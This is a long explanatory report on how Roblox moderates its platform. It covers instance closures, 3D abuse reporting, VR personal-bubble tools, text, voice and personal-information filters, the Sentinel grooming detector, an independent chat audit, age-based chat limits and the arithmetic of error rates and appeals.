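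If Roblox's software repeatedly detects violations in the same instance of a game, it shuts down that instance and leaves the others running. The players' screens blur, and a message explains the closure and offers them a new instance or a return to the main menu, according to Roblox's *New transparency into proactive safety protections in Creator Analytics* (2026).

At launch, only discrimination and romantic or sexual content could lead to a closure. Roblox plans to extend this to other serious violations. Knutsson reports that the company also wants to detect re-creations of real events.

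In March 2026, Roblox reported closing about 5,000 instances a day. It also gave creators a figure of 0.006%, but the wording left unclear whether this was a share of all daily instances or only of those that break the rules. If it was a share of all instances, Roblox runs about 83 million a day. The other reading would mean 83 million rule-breaking instances a day, which is hard to believe.

Neither number measures how much of the platform the software monitors. Roblox was working to cover 100% of playtime but did not say what share it had reached. Closures could rise because the software monitors more instances or because players behave worse.

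### What happens between two snapshots

Periodic capture can miss brief violations. Suppose a player makes an obscene gesture that lasts 3 seconds, and the software captures the scene every 10 seconds. A capture has a 30% chance of coinciding with the gesture. If the models recognise 90% of the violations they are shown, they catch the gesture 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9). These numbers are illustrative, not Roblox's own.

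A perfect model would raise that to only 30%. Capturing the scene every 5 seconds would raise it to 54%, but the platform would have to process twice as many pictures.

Repetition makes an offender easier to catch. If the player makes the gesture five times at unrelated moments, the software has about a 79% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.73^5). But one detection may not be enough to close the instance, because Roblox does that only after repeated violations.

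Waiting for several detections protects innocent players. Suppose the models wrongly flag one harmless snapshot in 1,000. An hour of play produces 360 snapshots, so closing an instance after a single flag would shut down many harmless ones.

| Flags needed to close an instance | Chance that five 3-second violations close it | Chance that a harmless hour closes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 30% |
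| 2 | 41% | 5% |
| 3 | 13% | 0.6% |

The table treats each snapshot as an independent trial, but real snapshots often resemble one another. If a harmless statue looks obscene from the pier, the models may flag it every time somebody stands there, and requiring three flags would hardly help. A symbol made of crates might appear in 360 snapshots over an hour, but a model that misses it once will probably miss it again. More frequent captures help most with gestures and other brief acts. For objects that stay put, a better model or a different camera angle would help more.

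### Wrong closures and deliberate ones

Before Roblox let the software close anything, the company ran it in what Kaufman called "shadow mode". The software flagged instances without acting on them, and human reviewers judged whether the flags were right. According to Khaleej Times, Roblox also uses screenshots and abuse reports to look for violations the software missed. Measured recall is probably too high, since a violation that neither the software nor a player noticed would not be counted.

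Human reviewers still check the software's performance every day. Roblox told creators that it wants to close instances only when the false positive rate is low, but its announcement gave no rate. If the reviewers check only closed instances, they can measure precision but not the false positive rate.

Even a correct closure affects people who did nothing wrong. If one of eight players in Harbour Run builds something obscene, the other seven lose their session too. The offender may then join another instance, as one creator pointed out below the announcement.

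Other creators worried that people would cause closures on purpose. One said that in a mining game where players build their own bases, somebody could load an offensive base, wait for Roblox to close the instance, then join another and do it again, all without cheating software. The creator of a game for trying on outfits objected that nobody there could check every outfit. Another creator dismissed the 0.006% figure because it includes games where players cannot build anything, while the closures may be concentrated in games where they can.

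Roblox responded that it checks every day for unusual numbers of closures in individual games and has people review them. When it can connect a violation to an account, as with an avatar or a chat message, it acts against that user. Objects that players build are harder to attribute, probably because the game's own scripts place them. Roblox was therefore developing tools for creators to identify and remove the person responsible, and a warning that would reach the game before a closure. It expected the warning to be ready in the second quarter of 2026, after the closures had begun.

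One creator suggested letting games send a single player-made object to Roblox's models for a decision. The game could then delete the object and punish its maker without disturbing anyone else. But offenders could also use the service to keep adjusting a design until it passed.

### How a player reports something in a 3D scene

Roblox used to investigate reports mainly through chat logs, which helped little when the problem was an avatar or a poster. Reports can now include part of the scene.

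When a player opens the report menu, the software lists everyone in the instance and discards those outside the player's view. It then finds the area of the screen that each avatar occupies by ray casting, or tracing straight lines through the 3D scene to find what they hit. At the same moment, it saves a screenshot. A moderator can then match each avatar in the screenshot to an account, even if several avatars overlap.

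Finding these areas takes 3.5 milliseconds on average. A game that shows 60 frames a second spends almost 17 milliseconds on each frame, so the player is unlikely to notice a delay.

The player can then mark the offender in Roblox's Highlight Mode. The first version cast a circle of rays around the player's cursor to find the avatar they meant. This worked for a handful of avatars, but it could not reliably pick out one flower among dozens of overlapping plants.

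The current version copies only the objects needed to draw the scene, because a complete copy of the data model could be far too large. The player enters the copy and selects the exact object to report, and the software attaches the object's data and a screenshot. If the object is the obscene poster on the harbour wall, Roblox can use its asset ID to find the same image in other games.

In March 2026, players' reports on Roblox led to the automatic removal of more than 19,000 avatars that broke the rules. Players added visual marks to about 19% of the reports that allowed them. For the rest, reviewers had to rely on the evidence that the software collected automatically and whatever else the player had entered. Roblox did not give the total number of reports, so we can't tell from these figures how often a report succeeds.

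This evidence comes from the reporting player's device, so someone could forge it, for example by adding an obscene image to the copied scene and reporting an innocent player for it.

Roblox compares its checks on evidence from users' devices to forecasting the weather when a few stations send bad readings, but it does not list the signals it uses. A forged outfit should be fairly easy to expose, because the server has its own record of what each avatar is wearing. A poster that only one device displayed is much harder to verify, but cases like this are also why evidence from the device is needed.

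Roblox planned, later in 2026, to let reports capture movement, which a screenshot loses. In August, Rezende (2026) reported in *Roblox Eleva a Segurança com IA 'Observadora' e Moderação Espacial em 3D* that the software now saves the last 20 seconds of the 3D scene and that moderators can view it from any angle. Rezende's details may not be reliable, because the article gives 19,000 avatar removals a day, while Roblox gives that number for a month.

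Roblox also made reports easier to complete. The form skips questions that do not apply, uses wording tested with teenagers, and sends each report to the team that handles that kind of problem, according to Roblox's *Major Updates to In-Game Reporting Tools* (2026). When relevant, the player immediately gets advice, such as how to block someone or contact a helpline.

When Roblox acts on a report, it notifies the player who filed it about 99% of the time. Players whose reports led to no action heard nothing further, although Roblox planned to add an inbox that would show them the status of every report. The company hopes players will eventually need to report mainly new kinds of abuse, which its software can then learn to detect.

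### What creators and moderators can do

Reports also help creators see problems in their own games. Roblox gives them a safety dashboard that shows how many different people submitted abuse reports per 1,000 hours of play. If players spend 2,000 hours a day in Harbour Run and six of them submit abuse reports, the rate is three per 1,000 hours. If the rate rises to nine after the creator lets players paint their own flags, the flags are an obvious thing to check.

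Counting the people who report, instead of their reports, stops one angry player from inflating the rate by complaining 20 times, but an organised group still could. The rate could also rise because reporting became easier, as it did when Roblox redesigned the form.

On Roblox's dashboard, creators can separate player reports about avatars, text chat, voice chat, audio and the game itself. They can also see which rules players thought somebody had broken, although players sometimes choose the wrong category. The dashboard alerts a creator when the rate of reports rises above Roblox's 90th-percentile benchmark. A separate chart shows how many instances Roblox closed each day for misconduct, but in March 2026 it did not identify the players responsible. One creator asked for screenshots to avoid guessing what had gone wrong.

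The main chart appears only for games with at least 1,000 hours of play a day, or about 42 people playing around the clock. Creators with smaller audiences have to find problems in other ways.

A creator who finds a problem can remove a player from an instance or ban them from the game. Roblox's ban tool also looks for other accounts that may belong to the same person. Creators can also change the game, for example by letting only trusted players paint flags or by checking each flag before other players see it. Roblox advises creators not to set games for under-18s mainly in private spaces such as bedrooms, because players can use them to act out sexual scenes.

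Creators can give trusted users the power to remove others, so a game can have human moderators inside it. A moderator who knows the regular players may recognise that two of them are joking, which a model given a snapshot could easily miss. But a moderator has to be in the same instance when a problem happens, and Harbour Run may have hundreds of instances open.

Players may not want to wait for a moderator. *Building Proactive and Instant-Reactive Safety Designs to Address Harassment* (Liao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight people who play games, six of whom had used virtual reality. Many complained that moderators were too slow. One woman's microphone had switched itself on and exposed her to harassment. She left the room at once because waiting for help might have prolonged it. Earlier research cited in the paper found that virtual-reality spaces have too few moderators,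 that moderators often lack context, and that players do not always trust them.

Better training may help with some of this, though it would not put a moderator in every instance. Roblox, Riot Games and a games-services company are working with the psychologist Rachel Kowert on a certificate for people who manage online communities.

### Tools that protect a player immediately

In virtual reality, a player can often stop unwanted contact without waiting for anyone else. Most major social virtual-reality games offer a personal bubble, an invisible boundary around the avatar. Some bubbles keep other avatars out, while others let them approach but make the two players invisible to each other.

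A bubble only enforces the distance that the player has chosen, so it works without evidence and without anyone judging whether a touch is an assault, a joke or an accident. The need for that judgment makes harassment hard for software to detect. However, a bubble protects only people who know about it and can switch it on in time. One former VRChat player in the interviews had never heard of bubbles. When a game switched them on by default, some new players thought it was broken.

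Liao and colleagues used the interviews to design a set of tools called Puffer. When a stranger comes too close to a player, Puffer shows an arrow pointing towards the stranger, and the player can raise a bubble by pressing one button. Players can also wear badges above their avatars, for example to show that they do not want physical contact. That badge automatically turns on a bubble, so other players cannot simply ignore it.

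Bystanders can also help. A player who sees someone in trouble can privately suggest a response, such as raising a bubble, which the recipient can accept with one click. To prevent players from using suggestions to harass others, Puffer blocks those who send them too often and lets anyone refuse them. Another tool helps players find quiet or uncrowded rooms.

The researchers tested Puffer with 16 people in eight sessions of two. In one test, the researchers played tag and the participants had to raise their bubbles before being caught. More succeeded with the one-button alert than with the menu, which some found almost impossible to open while being chased. Without the alert, participants also failed to notice taggers approaching from behind.

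In another test, participants watched two researchers act out an encounter. Six of eight participants recognised harassment when the researcher on the receiving end wore a "no physical interaction" badge, compared with three of eight when there was no badge. One participant who saw no badge thought the two might be friends and did not want to interfere. The badge plausibly made the situation clearer, but with groups this small, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in ten even if badges made no difference.

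The tools were fairly easy to learn. Thirteen of the 16 participants chose the right ones for every practice task without help, and the three who struggled had never played in virtual reality before. But nearly all the participants were between 18 and 26, and all attended in person in one American city. For ethical reasons, the researchers also avoided exposing them to realistic harassment. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a frightened player would remember the button, or whether Puffer would reduce harassment on a busy platform.

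Some participants disliked the protections. Bubbles can block friendly contact, such as the head pats people exchange in VRChat, and may make a sports game unplayable. The alerts could also be distracting in a crowded room. One participant found it stressful to decide whether an approaching stranger was friendly, and expected people to turn the alerts off and later regret it.

Badges carry a more serious risk, because harassers as well as friends can see what a player wants to avoid. The "Individual" badge signals a wish to be left alone, and one woman said she would not wear it on a feminine avatar because it might make her a target. Participants suggested less revealing labels, such as "busy" or "low energy". Liao and colleagues recommend keeping such tools voluntary, partly because many women already protect themselves by hiding their gender or avoiding strangers, and a compulsory badge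 could undermine those methods.

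## How well do platforms police what players say to each other?

A personal bubble keeps another player's avatar at a distance but does not stop that player from talking. Roblox filters text before other players see it, checks speech shortly after they hear it, and looks for signs of child exploitation across longer stretches of conversation. Since January 2026 it has also used age checks to limit who may chat with whom.

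### The text filter

If a player in Harbour Run types an insult, Roblox's software checks the message within milliseconds and replaces the offending part, or all of it, with hash signs before anyone else sees it. If the problem is profanity, the software may rephrase the message instead, as Roblox told Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, in 2026.

Kaufman, the company's safety chief, told The National that the filter has three layers (*Roblox expands child safety controls but Middle East chat remains off*, 2026). The first quickly blocks known harmful words and phrases. The second is a model trained on past chat and players' reports to recognise harassment, discrimination and other abuse. The third uses large language models to infer over time what a player is trying to do, such as get another player's phone number.

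Roblox reports that its text filters can handle more than 750,000 requests a second, but it gives no recall or false positive rate for them as a whole. It trains its models to remove anything that might break a rule, so they also remove some harmless messages.

When a filter hides a message, the sender can immediately try another wording. Roblox therefore experimented with on-screen warnings and time-outs in text chat, which reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties resulting from abuse reports by 6%. Filtered messages could have fallen because players learned to get around the filter, but other players would probably have kept reporting them. The fall in penalties therefore suggests that some people behaved better, though both effects are small.

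### The personal-information filter

Roblox tries to stop players from sharing phone numbers, addresses and usernames for other services, because someone who wants to harm a child can use them to move the conversation somewhere Roblox does not monitor. It blocks any personal information it detects, but loosens this rule for adults and for players aged 13 to 17 who have verified each other as trusted connections.

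A filter that searched only for names and numbers would miss many attempts to get or share personal information. ROOST, a nonprofit that Roblox helped to found, points out that "What school do you go to?" contains no personal information, but the answer could help a stranger find a child. Roblox's classifier uses a few of a player's chat lines to score how likely the player is to be asking for or sharing personal information. The filter blocks or allows the lines based on that score. The classifier processes 90% of requests within a tenth of a second, according to Roblox (2025).

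In Roblox's own English-language test, the classifier caught 98% of attempts with a false positive rate of 1%. But if each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a player who tried 20 times would have a 33% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, because a player can learn from each block. Roblox looks for messages that got through soon after a block, since these are more likely to contain a new way around the filter, and uses them to train the classifier.

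The classifier's score also depends heavily on the test. Roblox often reports F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The poster classifier described earlier, with 60% precision and 75% recall, would have an F1 of 67%. The first public version of the personal-information classifier scored 94% on Roblox's English test in 2025. In August 2026, Roblox released a second version and reported that it scored 91% on a refreshed test, while the first version scored only 63%.

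One likely reason is that the old version reads only the messages of the player it is judging. A one-word reply to a player who asks which app another uses means little by itself. The new version also reads the other players' messages. It gives separate scores for asking for personal information, giving it, and directing someone to another service.

However, the new version can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. When a conversation is longer, the software drops the oldest messages. A stranger who collects clues about a child's home over several evenings could therefore ask the last question after the software has dropped the first.

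### The voice classifier

Roblox cannot hide a spoken insult in the same way, because other players have already heard it. Its voice classifier scores clips of up to 15 seconds for eight kinds of violation, including harassment, sexual content and requests for personal information. It acts within 15 seconds. A player who breaks the rules may first see an on-screen warning, and can lose access to voice chat if they continue. Roblox's internal research found that suspensions reduced repeat offences for up to three weeks.

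Roblox's voice safety classifier misses a far larger share of violations than the personal-information filter does. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) reports that in English, the first version caught 30.9% of violations (its recall) and the second caught 59.1%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Roblox has described this relative increase as a 92% improvement, which could be mistaken for a recall of 92%. According to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026), the third version catches an average of 61% of violations across 30 languages, with each language weighted by how much players use it.

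Even the first version may have helped a great deal. After Roblox launched it with on-screen warnings, abuse reports per hour of speech fell by more than half in the United States. A weak classifier can still catch frequent offenders because it has many chances to detect them. But Roblox does not mention a comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

The average also hides large differences between languages. Roblox's *Voice Safety Classifier v3* lists recall of 75% for Polish, 60% for Spanish, 33% for Turkish and 30% for Greek. The newest version works about as well in Greek as the first did in English.

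### Looking for grooming across many messages

Grooming means gaining a child's trust in order to exploit them. It often starts with friendly messages that no filter would block. Since late 2024, Roblox has used a system called Sentinel to detect it.

Sentinel captures text chat in one-minute snapshots and turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares the embedding with those of two collections of earlier messages, one from players with long, clean records and the other from conversations in which moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment. The second collection needed only 13,000 examples, which is useful because confirmed cases are rare. According to Roblox (2025), "Hey, how are you?" is closer to the ordinary messages, while "Where are you from?" is closer to the harmful ones.

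New friends often ask where someone is from, so one such question is not enough to flag a player. Sentinel tracks the player's scores over time and measures their skewness, which shows whether a few unusually high scores stand out from the rest. The standard formula for skewness is the average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)³.

Suppose one player sends 100 messages, half with a risk score of 0.05 and half with 0.15. Another sends 95 messages that score 0.06 and five that score 0.86. Both players average 0.10, but the first has a skewness of 0 and the second about 4.1. Skewness does not rise just because a player writes more, so Sentinel is less likely to flag players who are merely talkative.

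When a player's pattern of messages looks dangerous, Sentinel passes the case to trained analysts, many of whom used to work for the CIA or FBI. They decide whether to act and whether to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Sentinel scores messages in near real time, but a child may have to wait for an analyst to investigate.

Sentinel contributed to about 1,200 reports to the center in the first half of 2025, when it accounted for 35% of the cases Roblox detected. That share was nearly 70% in the year to August 7, 2026, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. Both percentages count only cases that Roblox detected, so they don't measure the share of all cases that Sentinel catches. The share could have risen because other methods, such as players' reports, found fewer cases.

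### An independent audit of two million messages

Roblox produced all of these figures itself. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, May 2026) is a large outside test of what players see. Kaushik and Hasan recorded four popular games (Brookhaven RP, Adopt Me!, Royale High and Berry Avenue RP), each in settings for players aged 9 and over and 13 and over. The 336 hours of recordings contained 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users.

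Roblox gives researchers no tool for collecting chat, so the team recorded the screen and used software to read the text. The software discarded near-identical video frames and cropped the rest to the chat window. The moving game behind the window made the letters hard to recognise, so the software read several altered versions of each frame, such as one with inverted colours. To test the software, the team transcribed two hours of video by hand. The software recovered 92% of the messages in it, and its text was 97% similar to the original on average.

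The recordings showed chat after Roblox had filtered it, so hash signs marked what the filter had caught. It had hidden at least part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%. Roblox says it detected violations in as little as 0.01% of all content in 2024. That figure also covers images and audio, and Roblox may not count every hidden word as a violation. Still, the rate in the recordings is more than 400 times as high, so the company's percentage is a poor guide to chat in a busy role-play game.

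To find what the filter had missed, the researchers divided the messages into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each. Two people labelled a random 2,000 of these. They set aside 33 that were not in English and judged 287 of the remaining 1,967 (about 15%) to be unsafe.

The researchers then compared four language models on the labelled conversations. They ran the models on their own computers to avoid sending children's messages to an outside company. The model they chose, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, caught 71% of the unsafe conversations, but only 31% of its flags were correct.

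According to the paper's main text, the model flagged 7,254 conversations as unsafe, or 19% of the collection. A table in the paper lists only 5,208 that the model labelled "Absolutely UNSAFE". The larger number is also the total of a breakdown by type of harm, in which one conversation can count more than once, so the number of separate unsafe conversations may be closer to 5,208.

People reviewed 440 of the flags and confirmed 322, or 73%.

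| Type of harm | Flags reviewed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to another platform | 40 | 37 (93%) |
| Bullying and harassment | 60 | 51 (85%) |
| Grooming | 80 | 54 (68%) |
| Sexual content | 80 | 39 (49%) |
| All types, including others | 440 | 322 (73%) |

The confirmed share is much higher than 31% partly because people reviewed only flags the model was confident about, whereas in the earlier test the researchers had counted even "Possibly SAFE" as a flag. The 440 were also not a random sample, because the researchers reviewed each type of harm until they stopped finding new patterns. Multiplying 7,254 by 73% would therefore not give a reliable count of unsafe conversations.

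The hand-labelled sample is better evidence of how common unsafe chat was, but "unsafe" covered much more than danger to a child. Under the model's instructions, mild swearing, such as "damn", and any talk about sexuality were clearly unsafe. The most common harm the model flagged was profanity, in 1,425 conversations, followed by bullying in 1,350 and grooming in 1,255.

The audit's main finding is that Roblox's filter often missed harm that built up over a conversation, although it usually hid common swear words. In one exchange, a player wrote that they wanted to see another player, who replied with clues about their own location. The filter hid one message, but the conversation continued, and the first player said they wanted to meet that day. Most of these messages would be harmless between school friends, so a filter that judged each one separately would have little reason to block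 them.

The researchers also read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had repeatedly hidden. These users often changed their wording or spread a message over several lines until others could understand it. The hash signs made this easier because they showed users at once whether an attempt had failed.

Kaushik and Hasan recommend judging whole conversations, but acknowledge that doing this continuously for everyone would take far more computing power. They found that a small number of users accounted for most of the hidden messages. Roblox could therefore reserve slower, more capable models for users whose messages it has already hidden many times, and keep monitoring them when they move to another game.

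### What the audit could not see

The researchers made their recordings in 2024 and 2025, before Roblox required age checks for chat and released the personal-information classifier that reads other players' messages. Both changes address weaknesses the audit found, so moderation may be better now than when the recordings were made.

The researchers also saw only the chat window, and an exchange that stayed on the screen might still have led to an investigation or a ban. Sentinel was running during at least some of the period. People come to the four games to act out stories and talk, so players probably say less in a racing game. Private instances, which the team could not record, might be worse.

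Kaushik and Hasan call their findings a lower bound, mainly because the model missed more than a quarter of unsafe conversations. That is plausible for the full range of harms they looked for, but less clear for serious harms alone, because their definition of unsafe was broad and many flags were wrong. The paper includes no reply from Roblox, and the researchers were still sharing their findings with the company when they wrote it.

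### Who may chat with whom

Limits on contact can protect a child even when a filter would not detect the danger. Since January 2026, Roblox has required anyone who wants to chat to pass an age check. The user usually scans their face live, and software from a company called Persona estimates their age. Roblox then puts the user in an age group that determines whom they can talk to during a game.

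| Age | Text chat in games | Other players allowed | Voice chat in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 9 | Off unless a parent allows it | Under 13 | No |
| 9 to 12 | On | Under 16 | No |
| 13 to 15 | On | 9 to 17 | Yes |
| 16 to 17 | On | 13 to 24 | Yes |
| 18 and over | On | 16 and over | Yes |

Players in every group may also talk to "trusted friends" outside these ranges. Both players' limits apply, so a 16-year-old can chat with a 24-year-old stranger but not a 30-year-old one. The limits do little about bullying between children of the same age.

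In tests by a British certification scheme, Persona's age estimates for people under 18 were wrong by 1.4 years on average. An error of that size might let a 12-year-old use voice chat, which Roblox reserves for players aged 13 and over. Classifying an adult as a child would be more dangerous, because it would give the adult easier access to children. The average error for people under 18 does not show how often that happens.

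Someone can also use another person's account or share a device with an older sibling. Roblox looks for players whose behaviour does not match their recorded age and may ask them to repeat the check. It told Ofcom that it was still assessing the checks' overall effect. In August 2026, Australia's regulator found that adults could still contact children on the platform (Moon, 2026, *Roblox vows to make changes*).

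### Why chat is off in the United Arab Emirates

In September 2025, Roblox suspended in-game chat in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and much of the rest of the Middle East, by agreement with telecom regulators. The National's *Roblox suspends in-game chat in Middle East* (2025) reports that the decision followed concerns that adults could use chat to groom children. The difficulty of moderating Arabic was another reason.

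Arabic causes the most trouble in the filter's third layer, which judges intent. Kaufman told The National that Roblox wanted models built for Arabic that understand "the way children actually speak day-to-day" as well as the formal language. Everyday Arabic varies by country, so a model trained mostly on formal writing could miss a threat or a request for a phone number in a child's dialect.

Al Shouk (2026) reports in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* that chat was still completely off in the Emirates more than a year later. By then, Roblox had expanded its personal-information classifier from 17 languages to 189, almost certainly including Arabic. A long list of supported languages is therefore weak evidence that a filter works well in each of them.

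Regulators helped bring about the shutdown, so it does not prove that Arabic is the language Roblox moderates worst. Filters may also be weak in other languages whose speakers can still chat. Better Arabic models may not be enough to restore chat, since Gulf News' *Roblox chat in the UAE* reports that Roblox will turn it back on only in consultation with the region's governments.

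## How much can be checked, and what do error rates mean at this scale?

Roblox players write so much that even a very accurate filter can make millions of mistakes a day, even in the languages Roblox's software handles best.

### How much there is to check

In the first quarter of 2025, Roblox users sent an average of 6.1 billion chat messages and talked by voice for 1.1 million hours each day. With 97.8 million daily users, that is about 62 messages and 40 seconds of speech per person. Players also changed their avatars up to 274 million times a day in the first half of that year.

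If a moderator needed five seconds to judge each message, reading them all would take more than a million people working eight-hour shifts. Listening to the voice chat would take almost 140,000 more. Roblox has only thousands of moderators, so software has to make nearly all of these decisions. It also has to cope with busy periods, and the personal-information filter handles up to 370,000 requests a second, about five times the average message rate.

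Roblox separately counted about 1 trillion pieces of content between February 17 and December 31, 2024, or 3.1 billion a day. That is half the number of chat messages it reported for early 2025. The totals may count different things, since growth is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Roblox's *Q3 2023 California AB 587 Transparency Report* gives a total that also works out to 3.1 billion a day, at a time when the platform had 70 million daily users.

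Chat volume may have fallen since. Chat now requires an age check, which 57% of daily users had completed by summer 2026, and Roblox acknowledged that the checks at first reduced communication, according to Outlook Respawn's *Roblox advances safety goals while expanding AI team*. A newer company letter quoted by Net Influencer mentions only "billions of chat messages each day".

Xbox checked 14.8 billion pieces of content in 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Xbox parsed 14.8B pieces of content, according to 2025 Transparency Report*. In early 2025, Roblox users sent that many chat messages every two and a half days.

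There are far fewer worlds than messages. According to Epic Games' *DSA Transparency Report* for the year to February 16, 2025, the company reviewed about 5,000 Fortnite islands a day. Playing each for ten minutes would take about 100 full-time reviewers. Epic had only about 190,000 islands available in April 2025, so most of these reviews must have been of updates, repeat submissions, or islands that Epic rejected or later took down.

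### What a 1% error rate does to 6 billion messages

Suppose a filter checks all 6.1 billion messages, catches 98% of violations and blocks 1% of harmless messages. These illustrative rates match the results of Roblox's English test of its personal-information classifier, not its chat filters as a whole.

| | If 0.01% of messages break the rules | If 4.3% do |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 610,000 | 262 million |
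| Violations caught | 598,000 | 257 million |
| Violations missed | 12,000 | 5.2 million |
| Harmless messages blocked | 61 million | 58 million |
| Precision | 1% | 81% |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns. When violations are rare, though, about 99 of every 100 messages it blocks are harmless, because even 1% of an enormous number of harmless messages far exceeds the number of violations. If p is the share of messages that break the rules, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then:

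precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If 0.01% of messages are harmful, half of the filter's blocks can be correct only if it wrongly blocks no more than about one harmless message in 10,000. For 90% of its blocks to be correct, the limit is about one in 90,000.

People could not check all 61.6 million of these blocks, which at ten seconds each would occupy about 21,000 full-time moderators. A second automated check with the same error rates would raise precision from 1% to 49% if its mistakes were independent of the first's. In practice, two models trained on similar data would probably misclassify some of the same slang, so the gain would be smaller.

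### Why 0.01% and 4.3% measure different things

The 0.01% is the share of all content, not just chat, that Roblox detected as violations. The 4.3% is the share of chat lines that its filter partly hid in the games that Kaushik and Hasan recorded, so neither figure is the share of messages that break the rules. The share of lines partly hidden also varied by game, from 3.0% in Adopt Me! to 6.3% in Berry Avenue RP.

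Both figures can include harmless content that the software wrongly flagged. With the illustrative error rates, the filter would hide 4.3% of messages if only about 3.4% broke the rules, because (0.043 − 0.01) / (0.98 − 0.01) ≈ 0.034.

The same calculation doesn't work for the 0.01% that Roblox reports, because a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages would flag at least 100 times as much. Either the false positive rate is far below 1%, or Roblox does not count everything the filters hide as a detected violation. The audit makes the second explanation more likely, at least for busy role-play games.

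Neither figure counts missed violations. 0.01% of a trillion items is 100 million detections. If all of those were correct and made up 98% of the real violations, Roblox missed about 2 million, and if they made up 60%, it missed about 67 million. Roblox also reports that it removed almost all violating content before users saw it, but it could calculate that share only from the violations it knew about.

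Players' reports show that software missed some violations, though not how many. In the third quarter of 2023, Roblox attributed 44% of the 15.2 million items it flagged for harassment, hate or extremism to abuse reports. The 3% it attributed to "machine detection" may understate software's role, because the remaining 53% came under "moderator review", which by Roblox's definition could also involve software.

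### How teams set a threshold

A platform can choose a false positive rate it is willing to accept, then measure what share of violations the classifier catches at that rate. Roblox, for example, reports recall for voice at a false positive rate of 1%. A day's 1.1 million hours of speech would make 264 million 15-second clips, so that rate could produce up to 2.6 million false alarms a day. Showing an on-screen warning by mistake is tolerable, but automatically banning someone by mistake would not be, so platforms can require stronger evidence for heavier penalties.

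Better models can reduce both kinds of error. A new version of the personal-information filter produced 30% fewer false positives, and Roblox reports that this led to a 25% increase in the personal information it detected. Fewer false positives probably allowed Roblox to lower the threshold for flagging text.

These measurements depend on people labelling the test examples correctly. Roblox gives the same examples to several people and expects their labels to agree at least 80% of the time. If they agree less often, it treats the rule or the training as unclear and revises it. Because people can agree and still be wrong, it also tests labellers on a "golden set" of examples chosen by its policy experts.

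Whether 80% is a demanding standard depends on the examples. Suppose two people each mark a random 10% of messages as violations without reading them. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), mostly by both marking a message as harmless. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two careless labellers would have a kappa of 0. If each had marked half the messages as violations, chance agreement would be 50%, and 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. Roblox does not say whether it corrects for chance agreement or what share of its test examples are violations.

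An easy test would make a classifier look better than it is in use, so Roblox looks for difficult examples. It finds cases that earlier models handled poorly, has people and AI tools try to get around its filters, and uses language models to write artificial examples of rare violations.

### What software decides and what people decide

Roblox's policy is to use AI only where it has significantly better precision and recall than people working at scale. People handle rare cases, complex investigations and appeals, and check the software's work. Roblox's *2024 Digital Services Act Transparency Report* says the company regularly evaluates moderators' accuracy and retrains them when necessary, but doesn't give the results of those evaluations.

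The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to report how they divide this work. In 2025, Roblox took 2.56 million actions in the EU without first receiving a report. Software alone took 71% of them, according to Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The 2.56 million almost certainly leaves out most filtered chat, because Kaushik and Hasan found tens of thousands of partly hidden messages in just four games.

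In every category of Roblox's data, the number of violations that software detected without human help exactly equals the number of content removals. Taken literally, this means that people helped detect every violation that led to an account suspension or termination. But the match may just reflect a shortcut in how Roblox compiled the data.

### What appeals reveal

EU users filed 3.13 million appeals with Roblox in 2025. The company fully or partly reversed 32% of the appealed content removals and 11% of the appealed account suspensions and terminations. Across all platforms, companies reversed about 30% of appealed decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). On Xbox, 26% of appeals succeeded in 2025, according to Pure Xbox's *Xbox Reveals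 Safety Data For 2025* (2026).

Appeal figures don't measure error rates, because some people who broke the rules appeal, some who were wrongly penalized find appealing too much trouble, and a reviewer can repeat the original mistake.

Roblox's 2023 filing leaves a wide range of possible error rates. Users appealed 3.5% of 15.2 million moderation actions over three months, and 5.5% of those appeals succeeded. If every decision that nobody appealed was right, Roblox's error rate was about 0.2%. If those decisions were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the rate was 5.5%, or about 840,000 mistakes. Appeals succeeded 15% of the time for voice and 2% for text chat, which suggests that software or moderators misjudged speech more often.

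The 2025 report does not allow even this rough estimate. It lists more appeals than actions because its total for actions excludes penalties that began with another user's report, which people can also appeal.

Half of Roblox's EU appeals took less than an hour. People could still have decided them, since about 90 full-time staff would be enough to spend five minutes on each. Epic has a human moderator review every appeal, and LEGO's *Digital Services Act Transparency 2025* (2026) rules out automated decisions on appeals in its LEGO Play app.

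When Roblox overturns a decision, it adds the example to its training data. This cannot correct mistakes that nobody appeals, so a group of users who rarely appeal may keep suffering the same error.

Few EU users take their disputes to independent bodies. Roblox received 247 such complaints in 2025. The bodies upheld 62 of its decisions and fully or partly reversed 27. A typical case took 43 days. The bodies' rulings are not binding, and Roblox reported implementing 51.9% of outcomes.

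### What mistakes cost creators

For a creator, a wrong decision can mean losing work or income. Song, Hernandez and colleagues interviewed 20 American creators, seven of whom made games full-time, between February and April 2024 for *Digital Risks and Coping Practices among Roblox Game Creators*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

One creator lost access to their account for three days after uploading a picture of a dollar bill. Roblox answered the appeal only after the ban had ended. The creator was frightened that an automated system could "just cut off my livelihood". Another creator said that Roblox kept flagging assets that broke no rules, and feared that it would close the account after enough flags.

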